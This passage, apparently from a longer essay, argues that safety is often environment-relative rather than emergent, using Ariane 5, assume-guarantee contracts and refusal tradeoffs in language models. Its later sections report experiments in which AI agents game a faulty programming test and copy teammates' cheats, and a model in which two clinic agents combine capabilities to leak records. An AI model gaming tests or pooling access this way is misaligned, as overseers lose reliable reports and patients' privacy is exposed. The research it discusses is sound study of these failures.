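Multiplying the two units' separate failure rates would have been badly misleading. If each unit failed at random on one flight in 1,000, and the failures were independent, both would fail on only one flight in a million. But two units with the same software, on the same flight path, fail together whenever the number becomes too large. The backup protected against random hardware faults but not against this design error.

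The Board recommended switching off the alignment software at lift-off. This would have prevented the accident by changing only the timing of one component. Flight 501 therefore satisfies the first part of the test if the system is the whole rocket. It also satisfies the second part if the system is only one unit, since the same unit was safe on Ariane 4.

### How much depends on the boundary

The examples give different answers when the boundary moves, but one feature of each stays the same:

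| Example | Narrower system | Wider system | Can separate results predict the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun in a mall | Gun: depends on surroundings | Gun and shoppers: depends on relations among parts | Yes |
| A-type meets B-type | One vehicle: depends on surroundings | Both vehicles: depends on interaction | No |
| Mars Polar Lander | One sensor: depends on surroundings, including the software | Lander: depends on interaction | No |
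| Ariane 5: number too large | One unit: depends on surroundings | Rocket: depends on relations among parts | Yes, if the limit is known |
| Ariane 5: both units stop | One unit: depends on surroundings, including the other unit | Rocket: depends on interaction | No |

If an analyst shrinks the system to a single part, any interaction with the other parts becomes dependence on surroundings. Enlarging the system turns its surroundings into parts, but the danger is emergent only if results from testing those parts separately don't predict it. The last column depends on how the analyst divides things up and what tests have measured, but not on which things count as the system. The boundary therefore determines which system a danger belongs to and whether to call it external, but not whether its causes combine in an emergent way. Moving the boundary doesn't change the effect of a standard either,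 unless the standard also influences how something behaves.

So the bolder conclusion, that safety is relational *instead of* emergent, is false for the two vehicles and for flight 501. The modest conclusion is still correct, because the gun in the mall shows that safety can depend on surroundings without emergence. Leveson attributes the Ariane 5 accident to a change of context, while the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no relevant external factor. Both can be right, because she was describing the unit and the Board was describing the rocket.

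## What the distinction changes in assessing components and AI agents

Suppose driverless vehicles in a warehouse have injured several workers, and the managers want to prevent more injuries. If the vehicles lurch because two controllers send correct commands in an unlucky order, engineers have to analyse the controllers together, because buying better ones will not help. If the vehicles lurch no more often than before but the warehouse has become busier, the managers have to state how crowded it may get and keep checking. If the injury rate has not changed but people disagree about whether it is low enough, somebody with authority has to set the limit, because no test of the vehicles can resolve that disagreement.

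Engineers already have a method for establishing useful things about a component before it is in its final place. People who treat dependence on surroundings as a sign of emergence may mistakenly conclude that this is impossible.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where A is a set of assumptions about a component's environment and G is what the component will do whenever those assumptions hold. Datasheets often have this form, as Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023) note in *Pacti*. For example, a chip's datasheet might give limits on temperature and input voltage, then describe what the chip will do within them.

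In the formal version, a component M is the set of all the behaviours that people could observe from it. A and G are also sets of behaviours. An environment E satisfies the assumptions if E ⊆ A, meaning that everything E does is within A. When M and E are connected, only behaviours possible for both can occur, which gives the intersection M ∩ E. The component fulfils its contract if:

M ∩ E ⊆ G for every E ⊆ A

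Checking this does not require naming a particular site. A contract puts "safe in E" in writing, with the standard included in G.

A component's environment includes the other components, as *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) illustrates with a car's motor. Engineers can therefore combine two components if each one's assumptions are met by the other's guarantees or by the surroundings.

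### A sensor and a brake

Suppose one company makes a sensor for the warehouse vehicle and another makes its brake.

| | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The air is clear enough to see 10 metres | It sends a stop signal while the person ahead is at least 3 metres away |
| Brake | The signal arrives while the person is at least 2.5 metres away, the floor is dry, and the vehicle's speed is at most 3 metres per second | The vehicle stops before it reaches the person |

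On a dry floor, the brake slows the vehicle by 2 metres per second every second, so stopping from 3 metres per second takes 3² ÷ (2 × 2) = 2.25 metres. The brake's engineers can establish this without seeing the sensor. Combining the parts then only requires checking that 3 metres is more than 2.5. The vehicle's own contract is that it stops before it reaches the person if the air is clear, the floor is dry and the speed is at most 3 metres per second.

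Incer and colleagues give the general rule. If the contracts are (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), the contract for the combination is:

- assumptions: (A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ (A₁ ∧ ¬G₁) ∨ (A₂ ∧ ¬G₂)
- guarantees: (G₁ ∨ ¬A₁) ∧ (G₂ ∨ ¬A₂)

∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The second line means that each component does what its contract requires unless its own assumptions fail. In the first line, A₁ ∧ A₂ covers the normal case, in which both sets of assumptions hold. The other terms cover a component that breaks its contract, which a correct component never does. The researchers' software, Pacti, drops those terms and uses the sensor's guarantee to remove the condition about the signal from the brake's assumptions. The remaining assumptions are clear air, a dry floor and a speed limit.

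On a wet floor, the brake might slow the vehicle by only 1 metre per second every second, so stopping would take 4.5 metres. The vehicle's safety is therefore environment-relative, yet the engineers established it one part at a time. To do so, they only needed to know the conditions under which the brake will do its job, although Leveson is right that nobody can call the brake itself safe without knowing where it will be used.

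Contracts also show when a change requires new analysis. A sensor that needs only 8 metres of clear air and sends its signal when the person is 4 metres away can replace the old one without new analysis, because it assumes less and guarantees more. A sensor that sends its signal only when the person is 2 metres away cannot, because the brake's assumption would no longer hold.

### False and missing assumptions

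If a cleaner mops the floor, the assumption that it is dry becomes false. The sensor sends its signal at 3 metres, the brake works as well as it can on a wet floor, and the vehicle hits the person at about 1.7 metres per second. Both components have met their contracts, which don't cover wet floors. The remedy is to keep the vehicle off wet floors or fit a brake that can stop it in time on them.

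A missing assumption is harder to notice. The brake's contract includes no assumption about whether the person is moving. If a worker 3 metres away walks towards the vehicle at 1.5 metres per second, it hits them after about 0.8 seconds, while still moving at about 1.4 metres per second. Every listed assumption held and the collision still happened, so the brake never really fulfilled its contract. Its engineers had only tested it with people or dummies who stood still.

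The missing assumption may also concern the other component. Suppose the sensor needs at least 22 volts, but the brake draws so much current that the battery drops to 20. The sensor restarts, the stop signal disappears, and the brake releases. The sensor passed its tests with a separate power supply, and the brake passed with a steady signal. As with the batch reactor, the separate results do not predict the failure, so the danger is emergent in Leveson's sense. If the engineers had written the sensor's minimum voltage and the brake's current draw into the components' contracts, they could have found the conflict by comparing the two. Contracts can therefore make some interactions easy to check, but only after somebody has thought of those interactions.

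Adding the voltage creates another difficulty, because each component now relies on the other. "The sensor works if the brake does, and the brake works if the sensor does" is true even when neither works. Pacti reports an error when two contracts depend on each other in this way. Engineers can sometimes resolve the circularity by showing that both components start correctly and that neither can be the first to go wrong.

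*A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) defines components as incompatible if every environment violates at least one of their assumptions. For example, a vehicle's sensor might need 24 volts from a power line that its brake needs at 12. Moving the vehicle to a drier or quieter warehouse won't help. If some environment satisfies every assumption, restricting where the vehicle is used may be enough, but if none does, engineers have to change a part.

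A contract also leaves open what G should be. Whoever has the authority to set standards must decide, for example, whether the vehicle only has to avoid touching people or has to stay 1 metre away from them.

### Car parts designed without a car

Car makers use a similar idea in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. A "safety element out of context" is a safety-related part that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. The standard's guidelines, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), include examples of a system, a hardware component and a software component developed this way.

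The name is a little misleading because the part has an assumed context. ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, defines such an element by the assumptions made about its conditions of use. The car maker has to check those assumptions when fitting the part. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) considers whether Jailhouse, a program that keeps critical and less critical software apart on one processor, could qualify. If the assumptions did not hold for a new vehicle, engineers would have to analyse the consequences.

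According to *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024), engineers can verify such an element once and then use it "in any context". That is too strong, and the same passage requires the element to be consistent with the context where people use it.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when people skip this check. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's success in the KC-46, a military tanker, was enough evidence to use it in the MAX. But the MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

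### What a model can tell from an email

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the argument that safety depends on surroundings to AI in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A fraudster and a marketing manager may both ask a language model for the same email, which mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click on a link. The harm comes from the web page behind the fraudster's link, which isn't part of the model's input. So a model could avoid writing any phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

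Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests for such emails come from fraudsters, and the wording doesn't reveal which ones. Refusing every request stops 10 frauds and 9,990 legitimate emails. Refusing a random tenth stops about one fraud and 999 legitimate emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where people can see more of the context. For example, email scanners can check links, and an AI company can look for patterns across the hundreds of requests made from one account.

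The two emails are identical, and one is harmful only because of where its link leads, so the argument is about surroundings, not emergence.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse, and think it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to make them. They originally also listed sexual images made without a person's consent, but withdrew this exception after a reader pointed out that the model lacks information about whether the person consented. Many developers still block all such images, because doing so burdens legitimate users less than blocking all emails would.

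Their example is also less clear-cut for an AI agent that can open the link before it writes the email. Such an agent has more context than the models they had in mind, though a fraudster could show it a harmless page and replace the page later.

O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that changing the model is sometimes a good way to improve safety, while other measures belong in the system around it. This is compatible with most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say, because they ask whether anyone can tell from the model alone if a use is safe, while O'Keefe asks where to intervene. A sensor on a warehouse vehicle reduces injuries at every site, even though the number of injuries still depends on the site.

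How closely harmful requests resemble harmless ones remains in dispute. If 90 of every 100 people who make a certain request intend harm, a model that refuses them all inconveniences only 10 innocent people. Building a refusal into the model makes sense for such requests, even though the model cannot distinguish those 10 from the rest.

### A system's role as well as its location

Participants at a 2025 workshop agreed that the safety of AI depends on context, according to the report *Science of Safe AI* (2025). In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) define a system's context of use as its environment together with the role that people give it. The role can change while the environment stays the same, as when a chatbot that suggests recipes starts giving medical advice to the same user on the same phone. A contract that listed only physical conditions would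 not cover this change, so the assumptions have to state what people may use the system for.

*Unsafe at any AUC* gives a real example, though it classifies the case under poor perception of risk. An American healthcare model helped decide which patients should receive extra care. It used their healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spent much less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

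Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one's care costs $10,000 a year and the other's costs $6,000. A model that predicts costs perfectly would get full marks on a cost-prediction benchmark, but if it is used to measure illness, it will rank the second patient as healthier. The mistake is to assume that cost tracks illness equally well for everyone. *Unsafe at any AUC* treats safety as emergent, but this false assumption about the surroundings is enough to explain the case.

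Van Lier and colleagues focus mainly on robots that keep learning after people start using them. This is a problem for contracts, because the robots may stop behaving as they did when engineers tested them. The paper compares such robots to animals. People can't predict exactly what a dog will do, but they can infer a good deal about what it can and cannot do from its body and past behaviour. Similarly, a robot fixed to the floor with a 1-metre arm can't hit someone 2 metres away, whatever it learns. Guarantees about physical limits are therefore more likely to last than guarantees about learned behaviour.

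The paper also argues that people should only accept the risk that remains after designers have taken precautions if that risk is limited and justified, and if people can revise their judgement when conditions change. For example, hotter weather has led to children burning themselves on playground equipment. Whether a risk is justified depends partly on who bears it and who has the power to accept it.

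Van Lier and colleagues argue that designers can never align a system fully with human values, partly because whoever chooses the values may not represent everyone. Their own proposal has the same problem, since somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is justified.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

Groups of AI agents make the diagnosis harder, because each agent is part of the others' surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied such groups in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which used the same OpenAI model. "Reward hacking" here means passing an automated check by cheating.

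Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code specifically to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the problem. A cheating agent might write code that returned the wrong answer for that one test.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, where they could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The shared record labelled code as "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

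This resembles the batch reactor in that an agent that behaves well alone behaves badly in a team. But several of the experiments suggest that each agent was reacting to what it read, whether or not it had a working team around it. In some of them, Vaid planted a text file recording an earlier agent's cheat, and in one of these, 81 of 84 agents cheated.

Telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted also had a large effect. Agents in the teams were given this sentence, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to read. When Vaid gave the sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they worked in teams with an empty record and without the sentence. If the system is a single agent, the file and the sentence are both part of its surroundings, and its honesty is environment-relative.

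If the system is the whole team, the agents do interact, because they can read each other's cheats. As a rough illustration, suppose each of 16 agents has a 7% chance of cheating until it sees an accepted cheat, and a 94% chance afterwards. If they work separately, about 1.1 of them will cheat on average. If the same agents work one after another, each reading all the earlier code, and every cheat is accepted, about 6.5 will, nearly six times as many, because of how they are connected.

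Someone who had tested the agents only in isolation would not have predicted this, so the spread of cheating is emergent relative to those tests. But the emergence is weak, because the calculation requires only one more figure, the 94%, which an engineer can measure on one agent at a time with a planted file. Vaid recommends letting AI models see other agents' graded work during evaluations, which would test each model in more of the surroundings it is likely to encounter.

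The most direct test of interaction would keep the agents and their instructions the same and change only the connections between them. Vaid came close with 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any "accepted" labels. Some networks were clustered, so that an agent's neighbours were usually neighbours of one another, while others had random links. Cheating reached 34% in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones, but the experiment had little statistical power to detect such a difference.

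Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid used two problems, and on the second, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although each network contained an agent planted to cheat in every round. So part of the gap between 44% and 2% may be due to which problem the agents had.

Replacing the model may sometimes be enough. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another 2026 study, in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. To guarantee that an agent won't copy cheats, a developer would need to know which tasks the guarantee covers.

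Standards also had an effect in these experiments. The instructions forbade cheating, but the label "accepted" made it seem approved. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Rejection did not eliminate cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests labeling code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

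### Capabilities that are dangerous together

Vaid's agents could cheat alone but rarely did, so their teammates affected their behavior more than their abilities. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) examines what two agents can do together that neither can do alone.

Suppose one agent at a clinic can read patients' records, and another can send emails to outsiders. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. Spera represents this with rules such as {read, email} → {leak}, which apply only when everything on the left is available. To find what a set of capabilities makes possible, an analyst applies every rule whose conditions are met, adds the results to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. The set is safe if this never produces anything on a list of forbidden capabilities.

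No rule applies to "read" alone, so that set is safe, and the same is true of "email". When both are present, the rule adds "leak", which is forbidden. Two safe sets can therefore combine into an unsafe one. This could not happen if every rule needed only one capability, because anything reachable from the pair would already be reachable from one of them.

This is a clearer case of interaction than Vaid's, but it assumes that the analyst knows all the rules and has a list of forbidden capabilities. It also assumes that agents never lose a capability and that they pool everything they can do. The list of forbidden capabilities also introduces a standard.

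Spera concludes that checking components separately cannot guarantee the safety of the whole. The proof shows this for checks that test only whether each agent is safe alone, but it doesn't rule out contracts. If the first agent's developer guarantees that it will never pass on a record, the agents no longer pool everything, and the leak can't happen. Engineers can check this guarantee by examining the first agent. Spera distinguishes the result from assume-guarantee reasoning because neither agent breaks its guarantee, but neither did the sensor or brake whose makers had left out the voltage.

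The paper's other mathematical results need more caution. It also claims that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one, but its own example contradicts this. Adding "email" to an empty set gives one new capability, while adding it to a set containing only "read" gives two, "email" and "leak".

A contract between AI agents can also be formally sound and still fail in practice. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that records a payment within its budget. The record doesn't rule out additional fees charged by the service. A proof shows that a system fits a model of the world, but people have to check separately whether that model is accurate. For example, the clinic's first agent might never pass on a patient's record but still mention the diagnosis in a summary that the second agent emails to an outsider.
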